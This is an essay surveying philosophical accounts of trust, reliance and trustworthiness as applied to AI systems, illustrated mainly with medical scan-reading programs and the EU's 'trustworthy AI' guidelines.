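# Trust in AI systems without attributing intentions or morality to them

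## Trust, reliance and two kinds of expectation

Philosophers, computer scientists and policymakers study what people expect of AI systems that diagnose illness, assess borrowers or drive cars, whether those expectations amount to trust, and what would justify them. The European Commission set out principles for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and much of the specialist literature has repeated them since. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, attribute much of the difficulty in answering these questions to philosophers' existing theories of trust, which describe dealings between people. Those theories rely on motives, promises and duties, and it is far from clear that a diagnostic program has any of these.

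A hospital physician orders a chest scan for a patient who has coughed for two months. An AI system trained on earlier scans reports no sign of a tumour, and she sends the patient home. The following week, while the system is down for maintenance, a radiologist reads another patient's scan and reports the same finding. The physician sends that patient home too. She takes the same risk both times, that a wrong reading will leave a cancer untreated.

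She expects both readings to be right. She also expects the radiologist to look at the whole image, even at the end of a long shift, and to tell her if it is too blurred to judge. If he misses an obvious tumour because he was answering messages on his phone, she will be angry and want an explanation from him. If the program misses the same tumour, she may report the fault and refuse to use the program again. She may also be angry with the company that sold it or the managers who bought it, but anger at the program itself would seem out of place.

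### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that they will behave in a certain way. The physician relies on the program when she discharges her patient, because the decision makes sense only if she supposes that the reading is right. Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, takes this idea from Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that relying on an event means planning on it and working around the supposition that it will happen. McLeod adds, citing Sanford Goldberg, that a person can do this despite having doubts. On a night when no radiologist is on duty, the physician might rely on a program she doubts because she has nothing better.

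Trust is an attitude that a trustor has towards a trustee, which can be a person or a thing. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trustee that make trust well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Prejudice leads to the opposite error, withholding trust from someone who deserves it. A survey that found that patients trust scan-reading programs would therefore not show whether the programs are trustworthy.

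McLeod sets three conditions for trust between people. The trustor must accept being vulnerable to the trustee, rely on the trustee to be competent, and rely on the trustee to be willing. The competence condition applies to AI fairly easily. Durán and Pozzi compare a program that identifies cancerous moles with close to 95 per cent accuracy to one whose accuracy is nearer 35 per cent, and a person can prefer the first without attributing mental states to it. The willingness condition is harder to apply to AI.

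Because trust involves vulnerability, checking conflicts with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts another person to drive the car straight home after work, but then secretly follows the whole way, which leaves little trust. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car does not undermine trust in this way. Some philosophers have drawn on this observation to argue that trusting a machine means relying on it with little checking.

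Most philosophers hold that trust is a kind of reliance. The usual formula, which comes from Katherine Hawley, is that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". They disagree about what the factor is, and a minority reject the formula. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that practical reasons can be reasons to rely on something but not to trust it. A shortage of radiologists can give the physician a good reason to rely on the program, but it is hard to see how the shortage could give her a reason to trust it.

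### Predictive and normative expectations

A predictive expectation is a belief or supposition about what a person or thing will do. A normative expectation holds a person or thing to what it ought to do, so a failure counts as falling short and not only as a surprise. The physician has both kinds of expectation about the radiologist.

Either kind of expectation can occur without the other. A manager may hold a habitually late employee to a nine o'clock start while correctly predicting that he will arrive at half past. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) describes the reverse case, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

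Margaret Urban Walker uses the distinction to explain what trust adds to reliance. In her view, people who trust others expect them to act as they should, and do not merely assume that they will. Everyday speech blurs the two kinds of expectation. Someone who complains that the program "should have caught that" may be reporting a failed prediction, holding the program to a standard, or blaming the people who built it.

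### Intentionality and moral responsibility

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. The radiologist's belief that a shadow is an old scar is about the shadow. In debates over AI, the word often also means doing something on purpose. This is a different property, since the radiologist's belief came from looking at the image and he did not form it on purpose. Intentions, however, are always about something, because a person who intends must intend to do something in particular. So one could grant that the program has internal states about tumours and still deny that it intends to warn anybody.

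Whether something is morally responsible is a separate question from whether it has beliefs and aims. A two-year-old who deliberately pulls a cup off the table has beliefs about the cup, but sensible adults do not blame the child as they would blame each other. Being responsible in this sense means being able to answer for what one has done and being an appropriate target for blame. Proving that an AI system had beliefs and aims would therefore not settle whether it owed its users anything, and denying that it was responsible would not show that it had no aims.

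### Five accounts of trust between people

The main accounts of trust differ in how much they require of the trustee's mind, and this largely determines which could apply to a program.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the least demanding definition of trust. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes him as defining it as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent assesses that another will perform an action. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the definition, which MeatballWiki reproduces at second hand, adds that the trustor makes the assessment before being able to monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and that the action affects the trustor's own actions. If the physician puts the chance of a correct reading at 0.97, and that is high enough for her to discharge the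 patient without checking the reading, she comes close to trusting the program in Gambetta's sense. A trustee's motives matter here only as evidence of what the trustee will do. Jones calls such theories risk-assessment views, and critics complain that they don't try to separate trust from reliance. *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, by Baghramian and Panizza, credits the same worry to Goldberg and gives it as a reason for going beyond purely predictive views of trust in experts. Someone who doubts that machines have motives may count this lack of separation as a merit.

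Russell Hardin holds that a trustee must have interests. In a passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, he wrote that I trust you because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." You value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you your own reason to look after what I care about. This fits a radiologist who wants the physician to keep sending him work. The program probably has no stake in whether the physician comes back, although the firm that sells it certainly does. McLeod objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only to keep them around as material for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in the relationship and takes most of their interests into account, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. McLeod concludes that Hardin seems to have described reliability.

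For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, as distinct from their habits, their fear or their concern for profit. Reliance can continue after trust has gone. If somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have no choice but to go on buying there, and may count on security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier's first approximation of trust is accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. The trustee must therefore be able to care about the trustor, or about what the trustor has left in her charge, though she need not know that anyone is trusting her. Goldberg assumes that such caring is a moral motive, but McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, doubts that it has to be. A goodwill account may thus require the trustee to have a mind without requiring her to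 have morality.

In Karen Jones's 1996 account, trust still involves optimism about the trustee's goodwill and competence, but the trustor also expects the trustee to be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on her. This requires a more sophisticated mind, one that can grasp another's dependence and respond to it. Jones concluded that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be artificial. She later dropped goodwill from her account because it was too narrow if it meant friendly feeling, and a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive if read broadly. Her later theory still requires responsiveness to dependence, in that a trustworthy person finds the fact that someone is counting on her a compelling reason to act.

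Holton gives the best-known counterexample to the view that relying on someone's goodwill is sufficient for trust. A confidence trickster who tells you a sad story to get your money relies on your goodwill but does not trust you. Zac Cogley uses the fraudster Bernard Madoff as his example, and finds that even under an improved version of Jones's 1996 account, Madoff wrongly counts as trusting his victim. Cogley therefore adds that the trustor must believe the trustee *owes* her goodwill, which Madoff presumably did not believe about his investors. This normative expectation rules out Madoff's case, but it does not answer the objection that goodwill is unnecessary for trust, since people often trust strangers without supposing any goodwill in them.

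Holton's own account focuses on the trustor's attitude and names no motive that the trustee must have. To trust someone is to rely on them from what he called the participant stance, which means treating them as a person who is responsible for their actions, and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. But the stance seems to fit only a trustee who can in fact be responsible, so the account still indirectly requires the trustee to have a certain kind of mind. Cogley argues that, on plausible assumptions about the stance, the account does not resolve the trickster case either. Hawley objects that her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night while treating her as a responsible person. She does not want dinner to be a matter of trust between them, and if one evening there is none, he would be wrong to feel betrayed.

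According to Hawley, the dinner lacks a commitment. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Her example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so you get to eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague for lunch, but you don't trust them to provide it. If you start planning these lunches together and the colleague arrives one day with nothing, you may reasonably expect an apology. Commitments in her sense can be trivial or unspoken, and some, like the radiologist's, come with a job. Motive doesn't matter on this account, so a radiologist who reads every scan carefully only out of fear of dismissal is trustworthy in that respect.

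Hawley's account thus requires very little psychology, though a trustee must still be able to have commitments. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider whether a cancer-detecting program might have them through its design, since its designers meant it to find tumours even though it does not literally commit itself to anything. They object that if the design plan leaves out the most common tumours, a program that misses them still does everything its design lays down, and so counts as just as trustworthy as a program that finds them. Andrew Kirton gives a different counterexample. An enlisted man whose ship had sunk trusted the navy rescuers to set aside their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers saved the officers first anyway, and he felt betrayed.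 If Kirton is right, people sometimes trust others to break a commitment.

### Betrayal and disappointment

People who trust, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later writers have made this into a test that separates trust from reliance. A case is one of trust if a feeling of betrayal would be appropriate when the trusted person or thing fails, and one of reliance if disappointment at most would be appropriate. In Hawley's example, a shelf gives way under a vase, and the owner may be disappointed in the shelf but has not been betrayed. Durán and Pozzi similarly say that it would be inappropriate to expect loyalty or demand an apology from a lamp or a car. The test is about which reaction would be appropriate, not what people actually feel, so a driver who swears at a dead engine is not a counterexample.

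The feeling of betrayal can separate trust from reliance because it presupposes more than disappointment does. Disappointment requires only a prediction that turned out false, whereas someone who feels betrayed also believes that the trustee owed them something and failed to deliver it. They therefore had a normative expectation of the trustee. Philosophers who disagree about goodwill and commitment can still agree on this test, because each has some explanation of why the failure was more than bad luck.

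Distrust has a similar structure. The radiologist has nothing to resent if the physician stops sending him scans because he is overworked, but he will probably be hurt if he hears that she stopped because she thinks him careless, with no good grounds. Declining to use a program may insult its makers, but it insults no one else.

Trust does not always come with a readiness to feel betrayed. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting trouble, hoping this will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and parents whose hopes fail are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. A readiness to feel betrayed also does not by itself explain when the feeling is justified. A radiologist who faints in the middle of a shift, for example, has failed the physician without betraying her. The test has a more serious limit for AI. Whether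 it could ever be fitting to feel betrayed by a program depends on whether the program can owe anyone anything, which is the point in dispute.

The dispute is also partly about what the word "trust" means. Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds. "Predictive trust" is reliance together with a belief that the trustee will do the thing in question, and if the trustee fails, the truster can be disappointed but not betrayed. "Affective trust" includes the normative expectation, and the truster can be betrayed. The physician could have predictive trust in the program without supposing that it has a mind. Mark Ryan, among others, would call this reliance rather than trust.

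If she sets aside everything in her dealings with the radiologist that depends on his motives and duties, she still supposes that the reading is right, with whatever grounds she has for it, and the patient still suffers if she is mistaken. Is that trust? Whether or not it is, is it enough to justify sending a patient home?

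## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that the physician can only rely on an AI system, not trust it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, though they disagree with it. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the trustor, or keeps to its moral obligations. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so calling one trustworthy, or untrustworthy in the way a malicious person is, would be a category mistake, like giving a number a colour.

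People with quite different theories of trust can accept this argument. Baier held that trust requires goodwill, Hardin that it requires a trustee who takes the trustor's interests into her own, and others that it requires obligations. If a scan-reading program has none of these, it can't be trusted under any of the theories. Hardin himself wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests, though he might "come to rely heavily on it" (quoted in Hatherley, 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*).

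Anyone who thinks a confident prediction is enough for trust has to explain why it is wrong to say that burglars trust their victims. Hatherley imagines a thief, Stan, who has watched a wealthy homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month. Stan plans to break in next Monday and is relying on her to keep to the pattern. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, is relying on his GP of fifteen years to relieve a sudden worsening. Both men have good evidence and a lot to lose, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts the homeowner as Brendan trusts his doctor.

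### Ryan's five components

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It responds to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan limits his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. On his analysis, a person who trusts another is confident that the other will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what they do. The person may also feel betrayed if the other fails, and may expect them to act from a particular kind of motive.

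Ryan thinks AI can meet the requirement of confidence. He cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which half feared AI, but points out that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He considers competence, except for moral competence, mostly a matter of engineering, and gives the example of chess programs, which were still inadequate in the early 1990s. Vulnerability is easy to establish, since a passenger in a self-driving car is vulnerable to its software, and so are people who never chose to hand any task to AI.

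Ryan's first reason for saying that AI cannot be trusted is that it cannot betray anyone. He compares it to a computer that will not start, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the sofa while its owner is at work. All three can disappoint people without betraying them. He also discusses a harder case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a future car with a humanlike robot driver called Johnny-Bot. Tavani has to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because given its programming the robot could not freely have done anything else. Ryan agrees, and says that only full moral agents can betray.

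Theories of trust fall into three groups, depending on what motive, if any, they require of the trustee. In what Ryan calls the rational account, the trustor weighs the likely gains and losses, and the trustee's motive does not matter. Gambetta's definition is an example. The affective account requires the trustee to have goodwill. Ryan allows that engineers might program an AI system to have motivational states, but he argues that its decisions would not matter to it because it cannot feel anything. The normative account requires the trustee to have a commitment to the trustor, and to be able to understand that commitment and break it when there is good reason. For example, if a friend asks you to keep secret that he has a politician locked in his basement, you should tell the police. The trustee must also be someone it makes sense to blame.

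| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can narrow AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes, except for moral competence |
| Vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Does not matter | Goodwill | Commitment to the trustor | No, where a particular motive is required |

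An AI system can therefore satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance. In an example he takes from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The rational account implies that the women can trust him because they can predict how he will behave, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong. If they know why he behaves well, they may consider him reliable but not trustworthy, and he could disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan also cites Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may still differ over whether to trust them. Trust can also go beyond someone's record, as when people make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before.

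A defender of the rational account could explain the employer's case differently. The women can reliably predict fair treatment only where somebody would find out and punish him for treating them unfairly. They have much less reason to expect it when he gives a confidential reference over the telephone. On this explanation, his motive matters because it is evidence of what he will do when nobody is watching, and the women do not trust him because they cannot predict what he will do then. This would not satisfy Ryan, who could stipulate that the employer would be punished for unfair treatment in every situation. But it is then less obvious what the women lack, apart from his good opinion.

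Ryan's list does not settle the matter either. He says that the components come in degrees and that a relationship must have "many" of them to count as trust. A scan-reading program has three of the five. The two it lacks, betrayal and motive, are the ones a defender of the rational account would leave out.

### What someone will do and what they ought to do

Hatherley explains the difference between Stan and Brendan partly by motive. He also uses Nickel and Vaesen's distinction between relying on someone, which means predicting what they will do, and trusting them, which means judging that they ought to do it. Stan predicts that the homeowner will go out but does not think she owes it to him, whereas Brendan thinks his doctor ought to try to help.

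The contrast is too simple. The manager judges that the habitually late employee ought to arrive at nine but does not trust him to do so. Trust seems to require reliance as well as the judgement that the trustee ought to act. With reliance added, the view is close to Walker's, and neither the manager's case nor the thief's counts as trust.

Hatherley also claims that trusting someone places them under an obligation. He allows exceptions. If you trusted a dermatologist friend to take out your wisdom teeth, she would have no duty to do it, since she lacks the skill and presumably would not want the job. Clinicians do have such duties, he says, provided someone has told them they are trusted. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, denies that trust by itself creates moral obligations, and he seems to be right. A radiologist owes a careful reading even to a patient who does not trust him, because the duty comes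 from his job. But this objection does little to weaken Hatherley's conclusion about machines, which requires only that a trustee be able to have obligations, whatever their source.

Hatherley argues that an AI system can be relied on but not trusted, because it cannot be blamed. If it gives a wrong diagnosis and a patient dies who could have lived, people will hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. He compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise in the east, which he is supremely confident it will do. The comparison works for blame, but the sun is otherwise a poor example because nobody made it for a purpose and it cannot malfunction. A program that misses obvious tumours has failed at its purpose, even if it has wronged nobody.

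### Objections to calling machines trustworthy

The claim that trust in machines is a conceptual mistake is separate from the claim that talking about such trust does harm, because the talk could be mistaken but harmless, or correct but harmful.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, and AI systems are not our peers. She considers it more important that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because developers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold somebody to account when it causes damage. Investigators can assign blame in banks and governments by looking at accounts and logs, even though these institutions are also complicated and their employees' brains are harder to inspect than any software. Bryson wants software companies to record who changed the code, when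 and why, to document their testing, and to be liable unless they can prove that they took proper care.

She fears that companies will avoid this by blaming a system's autonomy or consciousness. She especially opposes giving AI systems legal personality, which would make them "the ultimate shell company". Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and she sees no way to build a system that penalties would deter in the same way. Ryan has a similar worry. Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold developers responsible for machines that learn and that nobody fully controls. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not reasonably deny responsibility for a crash on the ground that the car had made its own decision.

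Bryson and Ryan make a good case for keeping makers liable, but a weaker one against calling AI "trustworthy". A court could call a program trustworthy and still order its maker to pay, and Bryson names no company that has escaped liability because people spoke of trusting its product. Giving AI legal personality would be a much more direct way for makers to escape liability, but someone can call AI trustworthy and still oppose legal personality. The risk from the word alone is that it may distract people from asking who is responsible, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

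Hatherley argues that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to them. Patients will then depend on something that cannot return their trust, even if a doctor still delivers the news. Losing trust in doctors could harm patients, because those who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and keep to a treatment. In a 2019 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, DeCamp and Tilburt also argued against trusting AI in medicine. Zanotti and colleagues place them with Hatherley and Ryan among those who think machines lack what trust requires.

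*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes a study of people who had consulted AI about their own symptoms. Those who thought that the AI's assessment matched their doctor's, and who said it had helped them understand the doctor's reasoning, tended to report more trust in doctors. Disagreements were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI. Most people who found a disagreement asked for clarification, reinterpreted what the AI had told them or saw another doctor. These findings count against a general claim that AI erodes trust in doctors, but they are a weak test of Hatherley's prediction, because he is concerned with doctors who defer to AI and these patients used it to check doctors who had made up their own minds. People who already trusted their doctors may also have been readier to see agreement.

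*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* found that patients' trust in the tools depended on good earlier experiences with health professionals and on those professionals being accountable. One man explained his confidence by listing a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment to his shoulder. If he is typical, trust in doctors helps patients accept the tools, and Hatherley could reasonably ask what will support that acceptance once doctors have less to do.

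Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, object instead to efforts by governments and companies to make the public trust medical AI. They argue that asking people to trust AI means, in practice, asking them to trust the companies that sell it, and that many people have said why they do not. They discuss care.data, a 2013 English scheme for reusing patients' GP records in research and for other purposes. The public raised concerns about privacy and about commercial firms' commitment to the public good, and the scheme was eventually withdrawn. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about losing public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues reply that this account omits the fact that nobody took people's views seriously. They also cite legal scholars who found that, under English law, a clinician could be held responsible for defects in an AI system while the company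 that made it seemed to be protected.

They recommend aiming for reliance, backed by contracts, regulation and enforceable penalties. Trust might come later, if the companies earned it. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes a related proposal by Graham, who wants people to deal with commercial firms on the basis of "confidence", meaning reliance with a guarantee, so that a firm faces sanctions if it fails to meet conditions such as transparency. The paper criticizes him for not making clear how confidence differs from ordinary reliance.

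Kerasidou and colleagues want technology companies to be like the employer in Potter's example, who behaves well towards the women who work for him because he fears the consequences of doing otherwise. This may be a sensible way to deal with powerful strangers, and it does not require anyone to discover their motives. But it depends on regulators doing their job when the public cannot watch them, and it is hard to see how people could avoid trusting the regulators. The proposal also does not support the claim that machines cannot be trusted. It is about companies, which consist of people who can make and break promises, and the advice to rely on companies only under strict rules would be just as good if machines could be trusted too.

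### How much the argument proves

In ordinary speech people use "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably. Zanotti and colleagues note that someone can sensibly say "I trust my scale" or "I rely on my cardiologist." If Faulkner is right that there are two kinds of trust, Ryan and Hatherley have shown at most that AI systems cannot be trusted in the sense that includes a normative expectation. They have not shown that the other kind is not trust. Ryan declines to call it trust because it leaves out motive and betrayal, but people who do call it trust already know that it leaves them out.

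Zanotti and colleagues think that arguing over cases cannot settle this dispute. Philosophers disagree about both what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it, so they have no agreed examples to test their definitions against. The thief is the best candidate, because almost everyone accepts that he does not trust the homeowner. But his case shows only that prediction is not enough for trust. A theory could exclude him with a condition that an AI system might meet. For instance, Ferrario and colleagues treat the absence of monitoring as what distinguishes trust, and Starke and colleagues require intentions, but in a weakened sense that machines might satisfy.

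The betrayal test does not help much here. Ryan is right that people do not typically associate betrayal with computers, but the test was supposed to concern whether feeling betrayed is appropriate. He says it is inappropriate because a machine is not a moral agent and cannot be responsible, so the test can persuade only people who already accept that claim. The test also relies on a reaction that not all experts share. The international panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed to describe trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary power over a task, and said that this leaves the person who trusts vulnerable to betrayal.

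The choice of word matters, though, because people draw conclusions from calling someone trustworthy. If a colleague tells the physician that the new radiologist is trustworthy, she will expect him to speak up about a problem that his instructions don't cover, because he will see that it matters to the patient. She would be unwise to expect this of a program merely because its readings are accurate. It might flag a blurred image, but only if its design or training produced that behaviour, and she would need evidence that it did. Ryan and Hatherley are right that a good record does not justify expectations that depend on conscience, whichever of the two kinds of trust deserves the name.

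Mainz argues that even if medical AI cannot be trustworthy, this does not matter much, because we mostly care about its reliability. That is plausible for the decision to send a patient home, but less so once a reading has turned out to be wrong and the patient's family want someone to explain it.

The argument's second premise, that AI systems have no motives or obligations, is also a claim about particular systems at a particular time. In 2020, Ryan set general AI aside as speculative and described narrow AI as confined to limited tasks. The generative systems that patients now ask about their symptoms do not fit that description. His reasons for the premise, that AI systems feel nothing and cannot be held responsible, may well apply to generative systems too, but that needs a separate argument.

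### "Trustworthy AI" in the European Union

The European Commission's 52-member expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. It based them on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It used these to derive seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

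One of the members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them a compromise he is not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject, and dismisses the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only humans can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI would just make an untrustworthy government more effective at behaving unethically. He thought the language served to develop future markets. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) reviews the objections of Margit Sutrop, who held that trust in today's AI can only mean trust in the people and institutions behind it. A year after the guidelines, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, criticized the Commission's White Paper on AI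 a little less harshly. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they repeated the conceptual objection but called the continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

Zanotti and colleagues defend the guidelines' use of the word "trustworthy" because it gives regulators a way to ask for more than good performance. Accuracy and resistance to attack come under only one of the guidelines' seven requirements. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require reliability and something ethical in addition, and both offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. For people the ethical part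 consists of things like goodwill and obligation, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy, so the machine needs no motives. They would not extend the AI concept to lifts or thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque.

This proposal avoids the charge of nonsense because it no longer attributes a conscience to software, but it may not justify the word "trust". The skin cancer example is not very good, because a program that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a properly stated measure of reliability would show it. Privacy and human oversight are better examples of what reliability leaves out. Zanotti and colleagues illustrate the assurance involved in trust with Jessie, a colleague who holds a rickety ladder while you climb it and has a moral obligation not to let you fall on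 purpose. A program has no such obligation, so the assurance is of a different kind. If a program is fair and transparent, that is because people made it so, and Ryan could say that the guidelines would lose nothing by asking for reliable and fair AI from trustworthy companies. Zanotti and colleagues answer that extending the idea of reliance to cover ethics might encourage people to treat ethical problems as matters for designers to solve, and so take responsibility away from humans. But their own concept of trust in AI seems open to the same danger.

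The word "trustworthy" has since moved from guidance into law. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and its stated purpose includes promoting the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment by the provider or a third party. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, complains that the EU's rules present conformity with its standards as a chief mark of trustworthiness but never define trust. He finds this slightly circular, since AI then counts as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. He also doubts that profit-seeking companies will assess themselves strictly.

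Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, object to policymakers' reasons for wanting trust. They read more than a hundred academic, government and other publications, including the Commission's White Paper, and found a tendency to treat public trust as a resource that developers need to collect data on a large scale. They found less attention to whether the systems deserve that trust. They chose the publications selectively and do not present them as representative, so the sample shows that the tendency exists but not how common it is. The White Paper's description of trustworthiness as a "prerequisite" for uptake fits this tendency.

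Freiman accepts much of the criticism but thinks that people will keep speaking of trustworthy AI regardless, and so far they have. Even the United Nations University, which published Bryson's article under the title *No One Should Trust AI*, now uses the word "trust" more freely. In *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol*, Marwala (2026) advises readers of the university's website to trust AI "enough to use it, never enough to obey it". This advice concerns how far to go along with a system and how much to check it, and readers can follow it without deciding whether the system has motives.

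## The view that trusting a machine means relying on it with little checking

Several philosophers define trust by how little the trustor monitors the trustee. Monitoring means spending time, attention or money on checking, and being ready to step in. The physician's colleagues can see whether she asks a radiologist to confirm the program's readings, even if they don't know whether the program has motives. A radiologist's motives may still explain why the physician trusts him, but on this view they are not part of what trust is.

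The connection between trust and monitoring is older than the debate about AI. Baier's 1986 account made good will essential to trust. In 2013 she wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" (quoted in Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, *How much do you trust me?*, 2023), and added that people who increase their supervision display decreasing trust. Philosophers who drop good will from the definition have to show that reduced monitoring is enough by itself for trust.

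### Taddeo's e-trust

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo analysed what she calls e-trust, meaning trust in digital settings. She began with trust between programs, such as those that trade on an online market, because their designers set either the criteria the programs use to choose or the rules by which they learn those criteria. People trust for many different reasons, which are harder to model. She assumed that the programs are rational, meaning that each picks whatever best serves its goal.

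A buying program first calculates the fraction of a seller's attempts at similar tasks that succeeded. It compares this with a threshold, which has to be high enough that relying on the seller is better than the buyer doing the job itself. If the seller passes, the buyer delegates the job and does not supervise it. If the two have not dealt with each other before, the buyer can use a record of the seller's dealings with others, much as people use pooled ratings of websites. Two programs without any such record can still do business, but without e-trust. Taddeo compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first dealt with each other without trust.

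Taddeo calls e-trust a "second-order property" of a relation. Purchasing is a relation between a buyer and a seller, and e-trust is a feature of how the buyer purchases, namely with less effort. Elsewhere, Taddeo gives the example of Alice telling Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he looks for another shop instead of walking there to check. Communication is the relation between them, and Bob's trust changes what he does with the information.

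Taddeo offers a formula for the level of e-trust, y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses, from 0 to 1. If the trustor uses none, y is 1, which is complete e-trust. The level falls steeply at first, to 0.125 when the trustor uses a quarter of its resources. It reaches 0 at half, and −1, which she calls distrust, when the trustor uses them all. The exponent represents other influences, such as how dangerous the environment is, and she allows any odd power. The exact numbers therefore mean little, and her main claim is that e-trust falls as effort rises.

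Her argument for calling trust a property is less convincing than the proposal itself. She says that if trust were a relation between two parties, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This is a good objection to the idea that we trust people without qualification. But many philosophers already hold that we trust people *to do* particular things, and on that view we can trust a seller to post a parcel without trusting them as a lawyer.

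Taddeo applies the account to people through the example of two bank customers who have both told their banks to pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately and would rather run a high risk than think about it. Taddeo counts both as trusting. Her general definition, however, requires the trustor to consider the trustee trustworthy, and the gullible customer has probably not considered the matter at all.

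### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, use different terms for what these two customers have. *Simple trust* is a willingness to rely on someone or something without "control", which they define as collecting and processing further information about whether the trustee is reliable. Simple trust requires no belief about the trustee, so *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes it as noncognitive. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the trustee has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without control. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two.

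If the physician inherits the scan-reading program from her predecessor and acts on its readings without ever wondering about them, she has simple trust. If she studies the test results and concludes that the program needs no checking, but still sends every scan to a radiologist because she would feel uneasy otherwise, she has reflective trust without simple trust. Once she stops sending the scans because of the test results, her trust is paradigmatic.

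None of this requires the program to care about anyone. The same three writers made this point about medicine in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021). On their account, a physician trusts a medical AI if she relies on it while doing little to check or control whatever makes it worthy of trust, and this does not imply that the system has properties only humans can have. Ryan and Hatherley could accept that physicians sometimes adopt this attitude, but they would deny that it should be called trust.

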